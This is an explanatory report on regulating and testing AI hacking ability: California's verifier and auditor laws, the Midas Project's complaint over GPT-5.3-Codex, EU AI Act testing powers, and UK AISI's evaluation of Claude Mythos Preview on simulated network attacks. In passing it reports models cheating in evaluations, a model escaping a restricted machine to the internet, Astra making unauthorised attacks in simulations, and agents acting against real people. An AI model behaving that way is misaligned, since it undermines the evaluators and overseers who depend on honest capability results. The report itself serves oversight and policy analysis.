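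A designated verifier with these skills might be able to test a threshold claim, which is more than the Illinois audit requires. But SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to use a verifier or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a state commission on AI standards and safety, and audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the legislature removed both. Developers do have one legal reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

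The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for complying with state law. An outside evaluator that only measured whether a model could hack would probably not need to register.

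Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work for a company. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, and the auditor may not assign anyone who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final text does not. Licensed accounting firms can meet these requirements by following their profession's rules.

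AB 1405 also requires an audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would help keep readers from taking a clean report as proof that a model is safe, but the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, and the act doesn't require the company to publish it. Registration is also weak evidence of an auditor's quality, because the agency doesn't examine competence before registering an auditor. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, and it must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

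### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the system card, OpenAI described this as the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold and applied the label as a precaution.

OpenAI added safeguards against misuse of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers could use the model for ordinary programming, while OpenAI delayed full access for software that would run it automatically at scale. A separate programme gave vetted security professionals access for riskier work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

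Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law. Its complaint concerned safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards for models with high cyber risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

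OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Fortune reported that OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had treated the model as High, but disagreed about whether that was enough by itself to require the safeguards.

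Under SB 53, OpenAI would have a stronger defence if the Attorney General accused it of making a misleading statement about its compliance than if the charge were failing to follow its framework. On the first charge, it could argue that it had interpreted an unclear sentence reasonably and in good faith. The law's good-faith exception doesn't cover the second charge. There, a court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's intention when it wrote the sentence might not settle the matter.

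The Midas Project couldn't bring either charge itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The act also doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate a complaint, or to explain a decision not to. A dispute like this can therefore end without an official ruling on what the company promised.

The law helps watchdogs even without a ruling. The Midas Project could compare two public documents, the framework and the system card, and make a specific accusation within days. A company that breaks its own framework now risks a lawsuit, when before SB 53 it risked little more than embarrassment. Enforcement should work best for promises that leave little room for interpretation, such as running a particular test before release or publishing the result by a particular date.

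Vague promises are hard to enforce, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise of specific ones. Developers may also be able to choose which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework for the California law, so the legal duty to follow that framework might not cover a commitment that appears only in its scaling policy.

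OpenAI's caution also exposed it to the accusation, and nobody had to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex really was High. If the company had claimed that the model was below High, the Midas Project would have had no basis for this complaint, and outsiders didn't have the technical evidence needed to prove the claim wrong. A law whose duties depend on a company's own claims about reaching a threshold can therefore discourage early warnings, unless someone also checks claims that the threshold was not reached.

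The Illinois audit would have helped with part of this, because an auditor with access to internal records could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place and judged independently whether leaving any out was a material deviation. Since audits are yearly, that judgment might have come months after the release. The auditor would also have had to interpret the same ambiguous sentence, and could have accepted OpenAI's threshold claim without testing the model.

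### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. SB 53 has a clause stating that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a particular law was invalid. Cutting funding would put pressure on a state but leave its law in force.

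States kept passing AI laws despite the order. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month, Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that no one in its House voted against, and California added its two laws on verifiers and auditors in September. The order itself displaced none of these laws, which stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. DLA Piper also sees such a standard emerging, while Levi and colleagues call the laws a "patchwork". "Standard" describes the disclosure rules better, because one framework and one release report could satisfy most of them in all three states. The laws differ more on incident deadlines, filings and audits.

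A federal statute could extend the Illinois audit to the whole country, or replace all three laws with weaker duties. Each state already has a procedure for accepting compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report when they send the report to federal authorities.

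## 2025–2026: the European Union's power to test models

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives officials the power to test a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office.

### Which models the Act covers

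The duties most relevant to hacking apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could cause widespread harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate other models, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. This partly meets Governor Newsom's objection to size limits, because the Act could still cover a smaller general-purpose model that proved very good at hacking.

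Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. As under the Biden order, the notice can arrive well before the model is finished, but the developer need not report in it how well the model can hack. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

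artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for developers of these models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

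### Information, access and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the developer's model after consulting a board of member states. The Office may do this if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. When it is investigating systemic risks, it doesn't have to show that it has already asked for documents.

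Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send requests to a model. To check a claim that a model is below a cyber threshold, officials would need a version that rarely refuses requests. Article 92 does not mention such versions. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them, but a developer could dispute that.

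Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

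Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission lists further powers to require safety measures and to have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Developers still do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

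The AI Office played down the change. During the first year it had held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explained how they assessed and reduced risks. It said these talks would remain its "first tool of choice" and that it might use its formal powers if the talks were not enough.

### Tiers and model reports under the Code of Practice

The Act does not say what level of hacking ability is dangerous. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should decide. Independent experts wrote the voluntary, three-chapter code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act until the EU adopts a formal standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a presumption of conformity, but the code states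 that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Every signatory must address four risks, including cyber offence, which a sample framework based on the code (METR, 2025) describes as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". For this risk, the developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached.

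The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office can therefore learn of a likely threshold claim before the developer makes it. None of the three American state laws requires such a forecast.

Not all existing frameworks fit these rules well. The AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI how it measures "many" in its definition of Critical. The code requires tiers based on capability, while risk estimates, like those behind Google DeepMind's threshold, are an optional addition. Anthropic needs a cyber tier under the code, even if its scaling policy omits one.

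A developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for errors, including tests that may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. But the developer chooses the risk tiers, the margin and the criteria for an acceptable risk, and the AI Office reviews its reasoning.

That reasoning goes into a model report, which must include:

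- a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all relevant test results, with an account of how testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports by outside evaluators who took part, or a justification for not using any.

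The samples may be especially useful for checking a claim that a model has not reached a tier. An official who reads them may be able to tell whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the testers' software broke, as it sometimes did in the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Officials might then receive the test results three weeks after customers receive the model. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report every six months.

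The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American companies, because their government now runs a voluntary review that compares some models with a classified cyber threshold. If American law kept those findings secret, the report to the AI Office could lack some of the most relevant evidence.

The public is entitled to less information than regulators are. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* states the requirement more broadly, saying that companies must publish these summaries.

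### Outside evaluators and incident reports

The code makes outside testing the default, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves it to the company's judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, which apply if the model is already proven comparably safe or if the developer cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A company announcing unprecedented hacking ability could hardly claim that its model was comparable to an older one. The second exception is easier to use, because few organisations can test for advanced hacking and "reasonable efforts" is open to interpretation.

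Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

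The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on its result:

| Result to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

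Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules cover more hacking incidents than SB 53 does, because a break-in can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

### Who signed, and what companies objected to

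Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, adds Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The objection has some basis, since the code asks for forecasts of future capability and five random samples per test, while Article 55 is less than a page long and mentions neither. But the Act still applies to Meta. The Commission treats the code as one way of showing compliance, and a company that rejects it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

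Google signed but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. The Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. This protects companies that hand over unredacted evidence, but outsiders may never learn why the AI Office accepted or doubted a threshold claim.

### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August.

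Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests from the Commission about safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published summaries of that data or taken part in the informal talks. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, so the figure of 30 does not show how many inquiries the Commission opened into dangerous capabilities. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

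The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests went to leading developers. The Commission sent the requests a few weeks after several cybersecurity incidents at large AI companies. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

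Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission had already held close talks with them. A company that cooperated early may have avoided formal questions, and the public cannot tell which companies did.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for not doing so. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies. Virkkunen said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and pointed to its scientific panel of 60 experts.

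### Whether the AI Office can use its power

No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. The AI Office was still working out how to do the most thorough kind of testing. On 27 November, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It asked what access the outsiders should have and for how long, who might grade them, and on what grounds a company could redact their findings.

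Staffing is another constraint. Forkast reported in August that the office was recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring its total to about 165. Far fewer than that could test a model, because the new posts include lawyers and paralegals, and the European Commission lists units for robotics, innovation and health as well as for compliance and safety. In European Business Review, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have more than 200 staff.

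More posts would not necessarily bring in the right skills. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is "very small". Many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission can appoint independent experts, so it does not have to employ everyone it needs, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These measures may be enough to review a model report or commission a limited test, but an independent search for zero-days in hardened systems would require a specialist team and a secure place to work.

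The Commission's access to the most capable models has depended largely on negotiation. In May 2026, iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cyber model. OpenAI presented the offer as help for European defenders, which is different from giving a regulator an unrestricted version to test. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access.

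The American government can also limit Europe's access to AI models. In June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026) reports that Virkkunen responded by calling Europe a "trusted partner" and asking for cooperation on new models. In July, the Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models.

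The Act's definitions weaken the Commission's position when a developer keeps a model out of Europe. They exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A developer that used a model only internally, or supplied it only to American partners, could argue that Article 92 did not apply, even though someone who obtained the model could use it to attack a European hospital. Threatening to ban the model from sale would have little effect, because the developer would not be selling it in Europe.

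The Commission therefore has the most power over models that companies want to sell to Europeans, and much less over a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release widely. No public account shows that the AI Office has tested either Claude Mythos Preview or Astra. Britain's institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model, but it tested Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

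## Spring 2026: the British institute tests Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff had been using an early version since 24 February. UK AISI tested the model before Anthropic released it to selected partners, and British ministers were citing the results by 15 April.

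### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the model found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's researchers looked for them. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

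The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine that accepted ordinary network connections. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model built an attack that gave a remote stranger full control of a server. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but that flaw was not critical. It found another in the software that separates cloud customers from each other, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

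*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to exploit flaws and combine the pieces into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

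According to Anthropic, the 181 successes came from 250 trials against Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other defences that protect a real user. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can reliably exploit a promising flaw, but it does not show 181 ways to break into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

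Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify". As a partial substitute, they reported that contractors hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate held for the remaining reports, the model would have found over a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to contractors first, so those 198 are probably not typical.

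The other substitute was a list of cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the unpublished reports and exploits. It is impractical to produce a different document with the same code, so once Anthropic publishes the documents, readers can confirm that it already had them in April. Anthropic promised to publish them within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Until then, as the researchers acknowledge, readers cannot tell whether the files contain anything.

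Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In October it reorganised access into three tiers that security professionals can apply for.

Anthropic said its scaling policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require the restriction. Anyone checking the company's claims therefore had no defined threshold to test against, only separate statements about what the model had done.

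### Alarm and doubt

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), by the law firm CMS, adds that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, after a request from the governor of the Bank of England.

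British ministers could cite a government test as well as Anthropic's claims. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* reports that the letter cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable". A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation and called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. Both descriptions have some basis, because UK AISI found a modest improvement on short exercises and a large one on long attacks.

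In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They said that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They gave no test results, and their conclusion was broader than UK AISI's. They urged firms to patch faster and prepare for disruption, but said they were setting no new expectations.

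Sceptics questioned whether the model was as exceptional as the reaction suggested. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the question was still open, since UK AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored in a similar range to Mythos Preview on the institute's apprentice-level exercises, of which Mythos Preview completed more than 85%.

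Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Anthropic, whose own account implies that a weaker model could reproduce part of the bug-finding. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked", including in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers. They advised companies without access to Mythos Preview to start searching with public models, which could probably find many hundreds of flaws.

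The same evidence gives much less support to the idea that a weaker model could reproduce the exploits. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched programs. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but they compare the two models on the same task.

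*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a more controlled way to study the dispute. It uses six flaws linked to Mythos and keeps the software around the model the same. But rediscovering a flaw is easier than discovering it, because the person setting the task already knows that a particular program contains a serious flaw. A model may also have read about the flaw. Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when Anthropic asked it to exploit some old Linux flaws.

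Independent researchers could run such tests on public models but had no access to Mythos Preview. The November 2026 paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* concludes that independent evaluations confirm a large gap between Mythos Preview and other models. In one of its comparisons, GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-building. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested that spring, is less conclusive.

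### The simulated network attack

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to solve separate hacking exercises, as in the 2024 tests. It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, averaged over five runs per exercise, with up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of connected steps across many machines.

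The second kind of test is meant to reproduce such an intrusion. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the simulation, lists the stages: exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work. The model works as an agent with standard hacking tools, and testers score how far it gets.

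In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. Anthropic's system card describes what appears to be the same exercise, without naming the testers, and says that an expert would need over 10 hours. The two time estimates are compatible, but they suggest how rough such estimates are.

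The April version failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

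Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A human attacker on a monitored network has to work slowly and quietly, which may require different skills. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

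The table compares Anthropic's main claims with these results.

| Anthropic's claim | What UK AISI's tests add |
|---|---|
| The model found thousands of zero-days in major software | Not addressed: the tests used practice systems |
| It builds exploits and links them into complete attacks | Supported for weakly defended networks |
| It is far better than earlier models | Supported for long attacks, much less so for easier exercises |
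| People without security training can use it to find and exploit serious flaws | Not addressed: specialists ran the tests |

The first row matters most for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which depends on zero-days in hardened real-world systems. The closest outside evidence comes from tests of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. In the system card, Anthropic reports that outside testers found the model very good at escaping through known flaws or configuration mistakes, but that it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. In a separate test by Anthropic, an earlier version of the model got from a restricted machine to the open internet after a simulated user told it to escape. The results are compatible because the two environments were different, but either result alone would be misleading.

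### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts is a success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be much lower or higher. One standard method calculates a 95% interval for the true rate. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

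| Result on The Last Ones | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version: 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, the chance that one would lead by at least three is more than one in three. The newer checkpoint may well be better than the older one, and its success on Cooling Tower supports that, but six completions against three is weak evidence. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence that it is the better model. Another developer's model matched the April result within weeks, which makes it harder to treat Mythos Preview as unique.

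This uncertainty matters little for a claim of "reached", because one complete run proves that the model can carry out the attack. More runs only help estimate how reliably it does so.

A claim of "not reached" is much harder to support. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰), so ten failures in ten attempts do not rule out, at the usual 95% level, a success rate of about a quarter. UK AISI did not state how often it ran Cooling Tower in April. Even if it made ten attempts and all failed, it could not easily have ruled out a success rate close to the 30% that the newer checkpoint achieved in May.

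More attempts narrow the range slowly. Testers need 29 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after their free usage ran out. At those prices, before any discount, a run that used 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500, and 299 such runs would cost at least $747,500.

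An attacker may not need a high success rate. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. The simulation could not measure this because it had no defenders.

The calculations also account only for chance variation in the results. They assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult, and they do not reduce the uncertainty about how closely a practice network resembles a hospital's.

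### How elicitation changes a result

The tester's choices can change a result as much as luck can. In both of its spring reports, UK AISI found that models got further through The Last Ones when it let them use more tokens, and it expected further improvement beyond the 100 million limit. The April failure on Cooling Tower therefore applies only to the token limit used in that test.

UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. To compare models across years, it deliberately limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task and simple supporting software. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

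The token limit affected the results even for these models. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit. Its earlier failures on that task were therefore due to a shortage of tokens rather than a lack of ability. But without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute could no longer calculate the measure. Finding the limits of a model's ability requires tasks longer than any in this set, the longest of which would take a human 12 hours.

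Giving a model more help can lower its score. In the Firefox test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had correctly identified those flaws as promising but used up its effort failing to exploit them, and that it explored others once they were gone. A tester who ran only the original version of the test would have underestimated Sonnet's ability.

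Elicitation errors usually make a model look weaker than it is, but cheating can make it look stronger. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read what the model did before they count a run as a success. The possibility of cheating is also another reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can inspect over a score alone.

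A developer's claim that a model has not reached a threshold is weak evidence unless the developer reports the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and the exact model version tested. UK AISI published most of these details for Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint's results show that a finding can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same.

### Access by agreement

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It obtains models by agreement and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has agreements with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model, and it cannot stop a release. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview was Anthropic's.

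This arrangement gives developers influence over what the institute can learn. They can decide which version to provide and when, and a company that disliked a critical report could refuse access next time. UK AISI did not say in either spring report whether the developers had seen a draft or could ask for changes. In 2024 it gave companies its findings before their models were released, which helps them fix problems but is different from letting them approve the text.

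The institute's record is some evidence that it doesn't only publish what developers like. Its 2026 research includes the cheating study, tests of companies' internal monitoring systems and a report of OpenAI's Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also disclosed that agents in its own July tests had acted against real people and organisations. It publishes testing software that other evaluators can use, and has published a joint assessment with its American counterpart of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

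UK AISI's size is one reason developers may find its tests useful. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the developers. In February 2026 it put funding for the Alignment Project, a grant programme it runs with partners, at £27 million, though that money pays for research by others rather than the institute's own testing.

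Britain has no law that requires developers to submit their most advanced models for testing. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on such models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it cannot oblige the government to introduce a bill.

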